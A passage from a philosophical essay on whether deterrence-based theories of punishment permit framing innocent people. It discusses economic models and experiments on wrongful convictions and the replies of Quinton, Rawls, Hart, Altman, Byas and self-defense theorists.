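Framing someone for a real crime, like the murders in Carritt's example, affects incentives in the same way as convicting the wrong person by mistake. On Lando's argument, the 50 framings don't reduce deterrence in the city by even 0.05. The threat to the 250 known offenders is also restored, provided that a man who commits a robbery is still just as likely to be framed for another. If officials framed people for robberies that never happened, the original calculation would apply again.

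Lando considers three less direct ways in which convicting the wrong person might weaken deterrence. First, the police may stop looking for the real offender. He supposes, generously, that there is one wrongful conviction for every ten offences, and that in 30 per cent of these cases the police would otherwise have caught the culprit. Preventing every wrongful conviction would then raise an offender's chance of punishment by only three percentage points. The chance might not rise at all, since the police would have less time for other cases.

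Second, a known mugger might decide that if he leaves a victim alone, someone else will attack her and the police will blame him. But if there are ten other suspects, a 50 per cent chance that somebody else commits the crime and a 10 per cent chance that a court convicts the wrong person, his risk of being wrongly convicted is about 0.5 per cent. Third, a man who may go to prison for someone else's crime might care less about a further sentence for his own. But people with a criminal record are more likely to be wrongly suspected later, and courts punish repeat offenders more severely, so the risk of wrongful conviction may also make people try harder to avoid a first conviction.

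All these effects are normally small because wrongful convictions are rare and many people share the risk. The American murder rate was about five per 100,000 when Lando wrote, so even if courts punished a random person for each murder, each person's risk would be only five in 100,000. He concludes that our strong wish to avoid convicting the innocent must rest on something besides deterrence, such as fairness or the pointlessness of the suffering. But a prosecutor who expects that framing someone will prevent murders will not think the suffering is pointless.

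Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that Lando has overlooked the guilty person. Whenever a court convicts the wrong person of a real crime, the person who committed it goes free. They imagine a fine of 50 dollars and a 0.5 chance that an offender is convicted, so that the threat is worth 25 dollars. Now suppose that everyone, innocent or guilty, also has a 0.1 chance of paying for someone else's crime. On Lando's view the threat is still worth 25 dollars. But if these errors let more offenders escape, so that the chance of a correct conviction falls to 0.4, it is worth only

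$$(0.4 + 0.1 - 0.1) \times 50 = 20$$

dollars. In their model, crime therefore rises with mistakes about identity, unless mistakes about the act happen to fall at exactly the rate needed to cancel the effect.

The model assumes that the number of offenders who escape equals the number of people convicted in their place. Garoupa and Rizzolli say they could easily allow several escapes for each wrongful conviction, but the two numbers would still rise together. Real police forces leave many crimes unsolved, and in Carritt's example they cannot catch any of the murderers. Framing a man for a murder the police would never have solved does not let off anyone who would otherwise have hanged. The reply is stronger against a regular practice of framing, because detectives who could always close a difficult case this way might stop trying to solve them.

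Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, finds no consensus among economists about how wrongful convictions affect deterrence, and thinks both sides have neglected stigma. Part of what people fear about a conviction is that others will think badly of them. If courts often convict innocent people, others can infer less about someone from a criminal record, which dilutes the stigma. Rare framings would dilute it very little, and secret ones would not dilute it until someone discovered them.

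### Experiments with wrongful punishment

Crime statistics cannot easily settle this dispute because they do not identify wrongful convictions. Rizzolli and Stanca therefore ran an experiment with 192 students at the University of Milan–Bicocca. Each student decided whether to steal 10 euros from another participant, knowing how likely thieves and honest participants each were to be fined 10 euros. Thieves who were fined still kept the stolen money.

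In the first study, 48 students decided whether to steal under several sets of rules. When all thieves and no honest people paid the fine, stealing brought no profit, and 29.2 per cent stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3 per cent stole. When thieves always paid but honest people had a 50 per cent chance of being fined, 86.5 per cent stole. When thieves had a 25 per cent chance of escaping and honest people had a 25 per cent chance of being fined, 77.1 per cent stole.

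In the second study, 144 new students each made only one decision. This time wrongful fines seemed to weaken deterrence much more than wrongful escapes did, since 91.7 per cent of students stole when wrongful fines were possible and 75.0 per cent when wrongful escapes were. To find out why, Rizzolli and Stanca also varied how much money the students had at the start.

| Rule | Starting money | Result of honesty | Result of stealing | Share who stole |
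|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of thieves escape | €10 | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75.0% |
| Honest people may be fined | €10 | €0 or €10 | €10 | 91.7% |
| Half of thieves escape | €0 | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94.4% |
| Honest people may be fined | €20 | €10 or €20 | €20 | 77.8% |

In every row, stealing is worth an extra 5 euros on average. In the two rows with the most theft, the choice affects whether a student leaves with 10 euros or nothing, and in the other two, whether she leaves with 10 euros or 20. The students apparently cared more about the first 10 euros than the second. Once Rizzolli and Stanca allowed for this, wrongful fines made no more difference to theft than wrongful escapes.

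Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, obtained a similar result with 390 economics students in Copenhagen. The students played a public goods game in groups of five, in which each student had 20 points to keep or contribute to a common fund. Each point contributed paid 0.3 points to every member, including the contributor, so a student earned 0.7 points more by keeping a point than by contributing it. A fine of 0.8 for each point kept made contributing more profitable for her. When fines were imposed without error, they raised contributions from 24 to 86 per cent of the students' points.

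Markussen and colleagues then introduced errors with a probability of 25 or 50 per cent. At 25 per cent, keeping a point increased the expected fine by only $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, which is less than 0.7, so keeping it became more profitable than contributing it. Contributions fell equally whether the errors punished contributors or let off people who kept their money. They also fell when the fine was too low to make contributing profitable even without errors, which the inequality does not predict for purely selfish people.

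These results support the condition where errors are common and everyone knows the error rate. In both experiments the researchers announced error rates of at least 25 per cent, whereas in the imaginary city one resident in 2,000 is framed and nobody announces it.

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, a study by Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, tested a lower error rate, but its participants punished each other. In Bonn, 192 people played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In most groups, members could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing reports of what each had contributed. People contributed an average of 16.8 out of 20 when all the reports were accurate and 16.4 when one in ten was false, a difference that was not statistically significant. When half of the reports were false, they contributed 11.3.

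The participants punished someone on 12.8 per cent of the possible occasions when the reports were accurate and on 25.2 per cent when half were false, so they did not become more careful as the reports got worse. When half the reports were false, they earned less than groups with equally poor information that could not punish. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that where information is poor, it may be better to demand strong proof, even if this means hardly anyone is punished.

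### Whether people would stop respecting the law

The calculation so far assumes that people obey the law only to avoid penalties. But many people obey it because they think they should, and they may stop thinking so if the state punishes people who have done nothing wrong. Rizzolli and Stanca suggest that wrongful convictions might be worse in this respect than wrongful acquittals, because punishing someone who obeyed the law undermines the guidance it gave him, while letting a thief go doesn't deny that stealing is wrong.

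Markussen and colleagues designed their experiment partly to detect this effect, and did not find it. They also looked for a special dislike of wrongful punishment. They asked 190 of their participants how fair the average participant would consider each error. Of these, 58 per cent answered that fining a full contributor would seem unfair or very unfair, compared with 45 per cent for letting off someone who contributed nothing. Yet when groups could pay to choose which error they faced, they paid no more to avoid wrongful fines than would be expected of people trying to maximise their earnings.

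Neither result shows that legitimacy is unimportant. A computer fined these students a few euros or points for reasons they had heard in advance, and nobody has betrayed a student who loses money to a random error. The Bonn participants knew that other people were punishing them. After being punished, those who had contributed less than average tended to give more in the next round, while those who had contributed the average or more tended to give less. This happened to about the same extent whether or not the reports were accurate. Wrongly punished people may therefore cooperate less afterwards, but the Bonn experiment measured how people reacted to their own punishment, not how onlookers reacted when they thought the punishment was deserved.

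In *Taking Deterrence Seriously*, Lee (2017) makes these motives part of deterrence theory. Lee calls traditional theories "shallow" because they rely only on the fear of punishment, which does not deter people who are sure they will not be caught or who think the crime is worth the penalty. A "deep" deterrent gives people a moral reason not to offend, such as respect for others or for themselves, and works even when they could get away with the crime. Lee's wide-scope theory uses both kinds, and therefore supports education and treatment for offenders alongside ordinary penalties.

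Lee illustrates deep deterrence with the story of a Mr Lin, who worked for a loan shark and bullied people into paying their debts. When Lin saw a school bus catch fire on the motorway, he ran to rescue the children, and reporters called him a hero. He came to think his previous life was meaningless, left his job and opened a small restaurant. Lee believes Lin could no longer see himself as a man who ruined other people's lives.

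The theory also includes what Lee calls the minimal rationality requirement. Punishment is a means, so the state must not use it in a way that defeats its purpose. Lee takes that purpose in a liberal society to be protecting citizens' basic rights, and criticises prison sentences that leave people less able to live within the law after release.

Lee does not discuss framing. Framing a man violates his rights, but whether the requirement forbids it depends on how one understands the purpose. If the state should protect as many people's rights as possible, then a hanging that prevents several murders serves the purpose well. Lee allows measures that damage an important value in the short term if they achieve more important ones later. If the state must instead respect each person's rights, it may not frame anybody. But then the man is protected by his rights, and a theory on which only reducing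 crime matters would still need a reason to respect them.

Deep deterrence suggests a better argument. A state that wants citizens to respect one another's rights will have trouble teaching them to do so once they discover that it hangs innocent people. This argument depends on discovery, like the older claim that framing would destroy confidence in the courts. But some people know about the framing from the start. Lee points out that prosecutors, detectives and forensic experts partly control the process that would catch them, so the threat of punishment may not deter them from committing crimes. Their own sense of right and wrong has to restrain them instead. Officials who learn to fabricate evidence and watch an innocent man hang are likely to lose some of that sense, even if the public never finds out. Smart worried similarly about the kind of man who could bring himself to frame someone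 for good reasons.

This gives a deterrence theorist a good reason not to set up an office for framing people, because she would be training the officials who are hardest to deter. It is a much weaker reason against a single prosecutor framing someone once, telling nobody and then retiring.

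## Excluding the innocent by definition or by institutional rules

If a prosecutor frames one man, tells nobody and then retires, the bad effects may be too small to make this wrong under a theory that counts only effects. In the 1950s, Anthony Quinton and John Rawls tried to rule out such acts without adding up their effects case by case, Quinton using the meaning of the word "punishment" and Rawls using the rules of the institution.

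### Quinton's definition

Retributivists insist that a state may punish only the guilty. In *On Punishment* (1954), Quinton argued that they had mistaken a fact about language for a moral principle. By definition, a person can be punished only if he has broken a law, just as a woman can be a widow only if her husband has died. On his view, a judge who hangs a man for a murder he did not commit may do something dreadful, but he does not punish him. A moral rule against punishing the innocent is therefore unnecessary, because it would be impossible to break.

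Quinton agreed with the utilitarians that a society should punish because of the good effects. In his view, retributivism explains what the word "punishment" means, and utilitarianism explains why the practice is worth having. Carritt's objection then seems to fail, because a utilitarian who justifies punishment has justified only making lawbreakers suffer.

But a utilitarian has no special principle for punishment. She judges everything by its effects, whatever we call it. If hanging the framed man is not punishment, her justification of punishment does not cover it. The principle behind that justification still does, and by that principle, hanging him may well be right.

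Hart called Quinton's kind of answer a "definitional stop". Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, names Quinton's essay as the classic source of this answer, although Hart did not cite it, and sets out two objections that Hart made. One is that ordinary usage lets us describe punishing the innocent without contradicting ourselves, even though such punishment may be unjust. Courts have punished people for crimes that never happened, rulers have punished whole groups for what one member did, and officials have punished people they knew to have an excuse.

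Hart's more important objection is that even if, by Quinton's definition, only the guilty can be punished, we still need a reason to keep a practice with this restriction. A state could instead detain and treat everyone who seemed dangerous, whether or not they had committed a crime. The social scientist Barbara Wootton thought that concern with guilt and innocence made punishment irrational. She could agree with Quinton that a system without this concern would not be punishment, and count that in the system's favour.

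In the year Quinton's essay appeared, Flew similarly warned that people arguing about ethics are tempted to hold back "definitional jokers" until late in the argument. He also described a system, borrowed from the comic stories of Ernest Bramah, in which officials match the number of hangings to the number of murders but do not care whom they hang. Flew thought that someone who knew everything about how we use the word "punishment" might still not know whether to apply it here, because nobody had such a system in mind when the word acquired its use. A definition is therefore least reliable in strange cases like this one, which are the cases Quinton most needed it to settle.

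Other critics doubted that Quinton had understood what retributivists care about. Some retributivists, following Hegel, held that a criminal has a right to be punished, which Quinton thought an odd sort of right. Miller replied in *Mr Quinton on 'An Odd Sort of Right'* (1966), and in *A Theory of Punishment* (1970) he summed up his alternative, that this is the offender's right to be regarded as responsible for his actions. On this reading, guilt matters because of how we ought to treat people, which we cannot learn from the meaning of a word. It also suggests that the framed man could complain that officials hold him responsible for something he did not do. But Miller's proposal does not settle whether this complaint outweighs the lives that hanging the man would save.

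McCloskey, in *The Complexity of the Concepts of Punishment* (1962), accused many writers of assuming that "punishment" has a single central use, which they could discover by analysing legal punishment. If the word has several uses, a condition of its legal use cannot show that the retributivists' moral claim was only about the concept of punishment.

MirzaeiGhazi (2024), in *Punishment Moralism*, connects punishment to wrongdoing without going as far as Quinton. Hart separated the question of what punishment is from the question of whether it is right, and many philosophers have followed him in keeping moral concepts out of the definition. MirzaeiGhazi argues that the definitional stop is not a good reason for keeping them out. MirzaeiGhazi defines punishment as a response to perceived wrongdoing, and supports this definition with an argument about punishment's function. The definition uses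 a moral concept only to describe how punishers see the act they are responding to, so an anthropologist could apply it to a society whose morality she detested.

On this definition, an honest court that convicts the wrong man punishes him, because the court perceives a wrong and responds to it. The prosecutor knows that the framed man has done nothing, so it seems natural to say that the prosecutor only pretends to punish him. This is probably closer to how we use the word "punish" than Quinton's definition is. But a definition that only describes what people do cannot forbid any of it. MirzaeiGhazi's argument bears on whether Hart was right to keep morality out of the definition, but it does not answer Hart's question about the framed man.

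Quinton's point is still useful against careless critics. A utilitarian who wants to punish murderers to deter others has not thereby approved of framing people, and the critic has to show that the utilitarian's general principle would justify it. The connection between punishment and guilt also explains why the prosecutor has to lie, since his plan depends on a practice in which courts normally convict people they believe to be guilty. But that practice can survive the one secret exception he needs.

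### Judges, legislators and telishment

Rawls agreed that utilitarians understand punishment as a penalty for breaking the law. But he admitted that this definition leaves open "the real question" of whether a utilitarian's arguments for punishment also commit her to making innocent people suffer when society would benefit. He answered by distinguishing between justifying a practice and justifying an act that falls under it. He used "practice" to mean an activity structured by rules, such as a trial, a parliament or a game.

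Rawls imagined a boy asking his father why a man called J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father gives a different answer, perhaps that otherwise nobody could sleep in peace. The two answers are compatible, because a judge deciding J's case looks back at what J did, while a legislator deciding whether to have prisons looks ahead to what they will achieve. Rawls thought retributivists had described the judge's reasoning and utilitarians the legislator's.

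Carritt had claimed that a utilitarian must think "we" are sometimes justified in hanging an innocent man. Rawls replied by asking who "we" were. If "we" are officials, some rule must give them the power to frame people. The utilitarian has to ask whether an institution with that rule would be good for society in the long run, and Carritt had not described such an institution.

Rawls described a hypothetical institution, which he called "telishment", whose officials may arrange a trial to condemn an innocent man if they think this would be best for society. They may do so only during a wave of offences like the one they charge him with. Rawls imagined giving this power to senior judges, who would consult the head of the police, the justice minister and a group of legislators before using it.

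He thought the dangers were obvious once one pictured the institution at work. It is hard to see who could check these officials, how anyone could tell whether a particular telishment was authorised, or how the rules could allow such systematic deception without letting the officials telish anyone they liked. When a judge sentenced a man, the public would not know whether he was being punished or telished, and so would not know whether to feel sorry for him. They would also wonder whether the same thing might happen to them.

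Rawls added that punishment works rather like a system of prices, because it discourages some actions by making them more expensive. He compared an institution for penalising the innocent to a shop where prices change at random each day and customers learn the price only after agreeing to buy. Lando's analysis of mistaken identity weakens this comparison, because if officials frame innocent people only for crimes that really happened, a robber still faces the usual penalty for his own crime.

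### A secret exception

Most of the fears Rawls described depend on people knowing that telishment exists. Suppose the published rule requires courts to convict only people they believe to be guilty, but an unpublished clause, known to five judges, lets them frame someone during a wave of murders. People would still trust verdicts and see no reason to fear being framed.

Rawls could object that this clause is not part of a practice, since he thought that people must know the rules of a practice. He also required Carritt to defend an institution whose powers the public could discover. But if only effects matter, a utilitarian needs a reason to consider only public institutions. The obvious reason is that secret powers usually do more harm than good, but she would still have to show that this one does.

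An invented example shows what she would have to estimate. Suppose that the five judges use the clause ten times in twenty years, and that each hanging kills one innocent person. In half of the cases it prevents three murders, and in the other half it prevents none. The clause saves 15 lives and costs 10. Now suppose that each use has a 5 per cent chance of coming to light, and that exposure would lead to 20 further deaths because witnesses would stop helping the police. The chance that at least one of the ten framings comes to light is

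$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40,$$

so the expected cost of exposure is about eight lives, and the clause does more harm than good. If each use has only a 1 per cent chance of coming to light, the expected cost falls to about two lives, and the clause is better than a rule without exceptions.

The utilitarian's best argument against the clause may be that the judges will overrate their own foresight. If they prevent murders in only three cases out of ten, they save nine lives and take ten, even if nobody ever finds out. This worry seems realistic for people with the power to frame others, but it is about their competence, so better judges would remove it.

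MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Rawls include the question of whether utilitarian considerations would definitely lead us to reject telishment. Rawls claimed only that a utilitarian justification of it was "most unlikely". He thought that applying the utilitarian principle to institutions reduced, but did not eliminate, the danger that it would justify too much. His description of telishment does not resolve Smart's worry that an unjust system might be more useful than a just one.

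### Whether the rule binds in a single case

Even if no exception clause would be worth having, a prosecutor may still believe that breaking the rule once would do more good than following it. Rawls thought that a prosecutor who considered this relevant would be misunderstanding what kind of rule it was.

Some rules summarise past decisions. Someone who has often found it kinder not to tell dying people what is wrong with them may adopt this as a rule, but she can set it aside when a patient would be better off knowing. The rules of a practice, by contrast, make possible the acts they govern. Stealing a base, for example, is possible only in a game of baseball. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, people would think he was joking. Rawls thought punishment was clearly a practice in this sense, so a judge, like the batter, cannot defend a decision by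 appealing to the general good.

Rawls's argument shows that the prosecutor steps outside his office when he frames someone. But the prosecutor can admit this, and we can still ask whether he should do it. Similarly, a batter who bribes the umpire breaks the rules of baseball, but that would not settle whether he should offer the bribe if it would save several lives. Rawls's argument looks like another definitional stop, based on the rules of an institution instead of the meaning of a word.

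Rawls partly answered this in a footnote about promises. A son promises his dying father to handle the estate in a certain way, and nobody else hears him. Breaking the promise would not damage anyone's trust in promises, but Rawls argued that the son, as a promisor, is still bound and cannot simply do whatever would be best. To question the practice of promising, he would have to ask what it should allow in cases like his. If it let people break secret promises for the general good, nobody could ask for or give the kind of promise the father wanted, so the son has reason to leave the practice as it is.

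We could defend the courts in the same way. Citizens may want courts that will not frame them even when nobody would find out, and they cannot have such courts if prosecutors treat framing as an option. This is a good reason to appoint prosecutors who would never consider framing anyone. It is less clearly a reason for a prosecutor already in office to refuse when he has excellent evidence that one framing would prevent several murders. If only its good effects support the rule against framing, he can accept that everyone is better off with prosecutors who follow it and still conclude that breaking it this time would be better.

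Rawls also conceded that utilitarians would want every practice to allow the defence that following its rules would have had extremely severe consequences. He was writing about promises, and he distinguished this defence from a general licence to do whatever seems best. But if criminal courts allowed the same defence, McCloskey's sheriff could use it, since hundreds of people will die unless he frames someone. The courts would then be permitting something like telishment in emergencies.

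### Hart on aim and distribution

Hart agreed with Rawls that justifying the institution of punishment is different from justifying a particular punishment, but he did not think that good effects could justify both. He separated the "general justifying aim" of punishment, which explains why we should have it, from its "distribution", which concerns whom we may punish and how severely. According to Gardner, Hart thought that the general aim was to reduce future offences through deterrence or other means, such as incapacitation and rehabilitation. He regarded the suffering of offenders, however guilty, as purely a drawback of the system. But he agreed with retributivists that only offenders should be punished.

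Pomona College's *Hart's Combined Theory* explains that Hart treated good effects and guilt as both necessary to justify punishment, and neither as sufficient, to avoid problems in Bentham's and Kant's views. If good effects are enough, as Bentham held, then framing someone can be justified. If guilt is enough, as Kant held, then the state must punish the guilty even when the consequences would be terrible. On Hart's view, hanging the framed man is unjustified because he isn't guilty, even though hanging him has good effects.

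Hart rejected the argument that the second condition follows from the first because a system that spares the innocent has better effects. Critics of Rawls often object that punishing an innocent person would sometimes do more good than following the rule. Hart accepted this, and objected instead to how a utilitarian would describe such a case. On the utilitarian's description, we give up some utility to get more. Gardner compares this to exchanging a small amount of yoghurt for a larger amount of the same yoghurt, which leaves nothing to regret. Hart thought there was something to regret in punishing an innocent person even then, because we sacrifice a value of a different kind.

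Gardner thinks Hart missed part of Rawls's point. If a rule is itself a reason for acting, then someone who breaks it because doing so is best has still failed to do something he had reason to do. He can reasonably regret that, even if the rule exists only to reduce suffering. This is a fair reply to Hart, but it does not fully explain the regret Hart had in mind. A sheriff who hangs an innocent man to save a town should regret what he did to the man, not just his failure to follow a rule. Gardner does not claim that Rawls explained why guilt and innocence matter.

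Hart also denied that the rule of punishing only offenders depends on retribution being the aim of punishment. In a passage that Pomona College quotes, he considered the laws of Nazi Germany, such as a law against helping sick or destitute members of a particular race. People who break this law may be doing their duty, so the aim of making wrongdoers suffer gives no reason to punish them. Yet Hart thought it would be "a further special iniquity" to punish people who had not broken it. A judge who required proof that the defendant had helped someone would show some remaining respect for justice, even while enforcing an evil law.

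Hart's limit therefore has to be added to the deterrent aim from outside, so it does not show that deterrence alone would protect the innocent. Hart defended the limit by arguing that a society can fairly enforce its laws only if people have the opportunity to avoid punishment, which he thought mattered especially to societies that value individual freedom. The framed man had no such opportunity. But Hart's distinction does not determine how many lives would have to be saved to outweigh this unfairness.

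### Mobs that threaten the legislature

In *A Theory of Legal Punishment* (2021), Matthew Altman defends dividing the work between legislators and judges. He believes the state has duties to preserve public order and to express the public's resentment of wrongdoing. Which duty matters more for an official depends on what that official can know, since nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do. Legislators are well placed to study how a law would affect the whole country but not to examine each defendant, so they should think mainly about consequences. Judges and juries can find out what a defendant did but are poorly placed to trace how their verdict affects crime, so they should think mainly about guilt.

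Unlike Rawls, Altman does not treat the judge's concern with guilt as merely a useful feature of a utilitarian institution. But his argument from knowledge is weakest in the cases that critics of utilitarianism invent. McCloskey's sheriff has excellent evidence about what would happen, so if officials' duties depend on what they can know, he might have a duty to consider it. Altman has other arguments, including that courts which followed consequentialism would have to punish the innocent.

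Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, thinks that this last argument gives mixed theories no real advantage. He grants that they can answer other critics, who have called them ad hoc or doubted that consequentialism and retributivism can share a view of responsibility. He also grants that judges following these theories would refuse to frame anyone, even in a case like Foot's. But he argues that the same problem returns when the mob makes its demands of the legislature, and he gives two examples.

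In Political Necessity, the governing party has an ideal penal policy but is about to lose to the opposition in a landslide. The opposition wants to ban many harmless or beneficial activities and introduce brutal punishments, such as public torture, that would do more harm than good. Reliable polls show that the government can keep power if and only if it introduces some of these brutal punishments itself for existing crimes.

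In Safer Sacrifice, many people demand a law against blasphemy, which Byas asks us to assume would be unjust. Without the law, vigilantes will attack blasphemers. The police and the army are too weak to stop them, and many officers sympathise with the vigilantes. A law enforced mostly by fines would satisfy enough of the vigilantes to end the threat.

Legislators who consider only consequences have to introduce the brutal punishments in the first example and the blasphemy law in the second. Byas argues that these decisions share the features that made framing someone to appease a mob objectionable. The legislators sacrifice some people to protect others, and they let unreasonable threats determine what is right. They also distort the purpose of the criminal law, which is supposed to protect the public, because the cruel law protects people only from those who would do something worse if it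 were not passed.

Byas concludes that any reply that saves the mixed theory also saves the straightforward consequentialism it was meant to improve on. A mixed theorist could reply that the government should look for another way to win the election, or that the police should confront the vigilantes despite the odds, but a utilitarian could equally tell Foot's judge to keep looking for the culprit or to stand up to the rioters. The mixed theorist might warn that a cynical compromise would corrupt the governing party and encourage people to demand worse. Kai Nielsen defended straightforward consequentialism in a similar way, arguing that people would find out about a framing and mobs would learn that threats work. The mixed theorist might also accept that a fine for blasphemy is better than murder, just as some utilitarians accept that framing one person is better than letting many die.

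### How close these cases are to framing

A man fined for blasphemy does seem to be in a different position from a man who has been framed. If parliament announces the law in advance, the first man can avoid the fine by keeping quiet, whereas nothing the second man did could have saved him. Byas replies that legislators guided only by consequences might rush the law through and enforce it at once, or apply it to things people said before it existed.

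This reply works against a theory that lets legislators consider only consequences. It is weaker against Hart, who distinguished between two questions about punishment but need not have assigned one to legislators and the other to judges. A retroactive law determines whom the state will punish, so it concerns distribution and can be subject to a limit on distribution. If that limit is based on giving people an opportunity to avoid punishment, a retroactive law plainly violates it.

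But Hart's limit does not protect a man who commits blasphemy after the law comes into force. Benn distinguished guilt in law from guilt in morals, and this man is guilty in law even if he is morally innocent. Hart's remarks about Nazi Germany show that he understood how little this kind of protection achieves when the law itself is evil. The brutally punished burglars in Political Necessity are guilty in both senses and can complain only about how severely the state treats them, so they need another kind of protection.

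Political Necessity and Safer Sacrifice are both about giving in to threats, so they do not directly show what a deterrence-based theory would require. Byas has another pair of examples that does. Suppose almost everyone believes the defendant in a famous trial is guilty, but the judge and jury know he is innocent. Nobody will riot if they acquit him, but convicting him would deter many people from crime. In Byas's counterpart for legislators, people wrongly believe that an honest line of business is a front for organised crime, and where such businesses open, they conclude that the authorities tolerate crime. The legislators know the belief is false, but banning the business would still deter people from breaking the law.

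The ban resembles Carritt's example because it uses a false belief and makes honest people suffer so that others will behave. It is unjust to the owners, who lose their living. But an owner can stay out of prison by closing his shop, so anyone who thinks the worst thing about framing is that the victim cannot escape will think the ban less bad than framing.

Byas's closest parallel to framing comes from a 1990 article by Saul Smilansky and concerns the standard of proof. Suppose that lowering the standard would deter and lock up many more criminals but also convict more innocent people, who could not avoid this risk by obeying the law. A law-abiding person may be much more likely to become the victim of a crime than to be wrongly convicted, so the lower standard could make her safer overall. Smilansky argued that under plausible conditions utilitarianism would require such a change, and that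 we would then knowingly punish innocent people far more often than we do now. Legislatures are the bodies most likely to change the standard of proof, so a mixed theory on which they should be consequentialists seems to have the same implication.

Altman thinks Smilansky's argument applies to classical utilitarianism but not to a consequentialism whose goal is to protect people's rights. Byas doubts this, because criminals violate rights too. If a lower standard of proof led to 1,000 more wrongful convictions but prevented 5,000 serious assaults, a theory whose goal is to minimise rights violations would seem to support it. Byas also describes a version of Political Necessity in which the lower standard would not deter anybody, but the government has to adopt it to keep the opposition out of power.

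These legislators know that courts will convict more innocent people, but not which ones. Each court still believes that the defendant in front of it is probably guilty. On Atiq's view, imposing a risk of undeserved punishment is less bad than punishing someone known to be innocent, so a mixed theory that allows only the first is better than a theory that allows both. Byas therefore goes too far when he claims that mixed theories fare no better than straightforward consequentialism. But if we object to framing because officials sacrifice innocent people whenever the benefits outweigh the harm, he is right that moving the calculation from the court to the legislature does not remove the problem.

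### Limits on what legislators may do

A mixed theorist could answer Byas by limiting the legislature as well as the courts. One proposal is to adopt negative retributivism at both levels, so that desert limits both legislators and judges. Another is to let legislators punish only acts by which people forfeit some of their rights, and only in ways that affect the forfeited rights. Within either limit, legislators could choose whatever laws had the best effects.

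Altman calls himself a negative retributivist. In his theory, guilt gives a judge sufficient reason to punish, but when we consider the whole system from outside, desert is only a necessary condition for punishment. Byas finds it unclear whether Altman means this condition to restrict legislators. Byas accepts that such a restriction would greatly reduce his worries and might resolve them, but he gives two reasons to doubt that a mixed theorist can adopt it.

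For desert to guide legislators, people would have to deserve punishment, or forfeit rights, independently of the criminal law. If the statutes determine what people deserve, legislators cannot use desert to decide which statutes to pass. They would also need at least a rough way of measuring desert. Yet many people are drawn to mixed theories because they doubt that anyone can measure it, and Altman himself argues against using desert to set the scale of penalties.

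This objection is stronger against a limit on severity than against a limit that protects the innocent. Legislators may have no idea whether a vandal deserves two months in prison or six, but they can still be confident that an honest shopkeeper deserves no punishment for running his business. A mixed theorist could use desert only to judge who deserves no punishment. That would rule out the ban on the unpopular business and perhaps the blasphemy law, but she would need another reason to reject the brutal punishments in Political Necessity.

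Byas also doubts that the theory would still differ much from retributivism. Most retributivists already allow consequences to influence which crimes the state should punish and how. If desert determines whether the state may punish someone, and consequences determine only whether doing so is worthwhile, retributivists may regard the mixed theory as a version of their own. This matters a great deal to a deterrence theorist, because she would have to rely on desert to protect the innocent man, and deterrence would only help her choose among the penalties that desert allows. It need not worry someone who only wants to know whether the prosecutor may frame him.

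## Requiring that the person punished helped create the threat

Hart protected the framed man by adding a principle of fairness to the aim of deterring crime. Other philosophers have tried to derive that protection from the justification for deterrence itself. They argue that the state may punish for the same reason that a person under attack may hit back, and that this reason does not justify harming bystanders. A woman may injure a man to stop him attacking her, but she may not injure someone across the street, even if seeing this would make her attacker run away. The framed man has put nobody in danger, so on this view officials may not hang him to protect people from murderers.

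### Who should bear a harm that somebody must bear

Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, imagines that Chris attacks Kari, a tourist who has legally bought marijuana in Colorado, because she will not give him any. If Kari can escape injury only by injuring Chris, most people think she may do so. Cogley explains this by a principle of justice: if one person's wrongful conduct means that either he or someone else must suffer a harm, it is fair for him to suffer it. The harm to him must be necessary, so Kari may not injure Chris if she could confuse him by blowing smoke in his face and then run away. It must also be proportionate, so nobody may kill him to stop him flicking her ear. A passer-by may injure Chris on Kari's behalf if she cannot defend herself.

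The principle does not depend on what people deserve. Cogley borrows an example from Deirdre Golash in which the cellmate of the murderer Charles Manson threatens to kill me. I may not kill Manson to distract the cellmate, however wicked Manson is, because Manson is not responsible for this threat. Causing a danger is not enough either. A bank clerk who innocently mentions that the alarm is broken may cause a robbery, but she has done nothing to make herself a fair target.

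This principle clearly protects Carritt's victim, but it is harder to see how it allows the state to punish anybody. By the time a thief comes to court, his theft is over, and a sentence that deters other people prevents thefts he has nothing to do with. He seems to have no more connection to those thefts than Manson has to his cellmate's threat.

### What an unpunished attack leads to

One answer is that the thief does have something to do with them. Farrell (1990), in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, describes a place without police, where someone attacks me and other people see that I do not retaliate. His argument has these steps:

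1. If someone knowingly and wrongfully forces another person to choose between harming him and suffering harm herself, she may harm him, roughly in proportion to what she would otherwise suffer.
2. When an attacker gets away with it, some people who would not have dared to attack his victim may now do so.
3. A higher risk of wrongful harm is itself a harm.
4. So the attacker has forced his victim to choose between harming him and suffering a further harm.
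5. So she may harm him in order to deter the others.

This principle limits how much punishment deterrence can justify. Suppose a woman has a 10 per cent chance of being robbed in the coming year. A man robs her, and if he goes unpunished, her chance of being robbed again rises to 16 per cent. If six months in prison would bring it back to 10 per cent, the principle allows six months. If two years would bring it down to 4 per cent, the principle does not allow the extra eighteen months, because the robber is not responsible for the risk she already faced. Farrell recognises that most people would want to punish him more than the principle can justify.

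This requirement protects innocent people even when acquitting them would be dangerous. In Byas's example of a famous trial, almost everyone wrongly believes the defendant is guilty. If the court acquits him, would-be criminals will think he got away with it, and crime may rise just as it would if a real offender went free. But the defendant did not cause this by any wrongful act, so the principle gives nobody a right to punish him for it.

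Farrell's argument works best for a small community in which everyone watches what happens to each attacker. In a city of 100,000 households, one unpunished burglary might raise each household's risk of burglary by one in a million. That adds up to a tenth of a burglary, and a penalty proportionate to that would be far lighter than the usual sentence. If nobody else learns of the burglary, it emboldens only the burglar. So this version connects the thief with only some later thefts, and perhaps very few.

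### Threatening first

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by starting with the threat. Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, argued that punishment is at bottom a practice of protecting ourselves by making threats. To support this he imagined machines that detect wrongdoers and retaliate automatically. Once someone has switched on such a machine, nobody can stop it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

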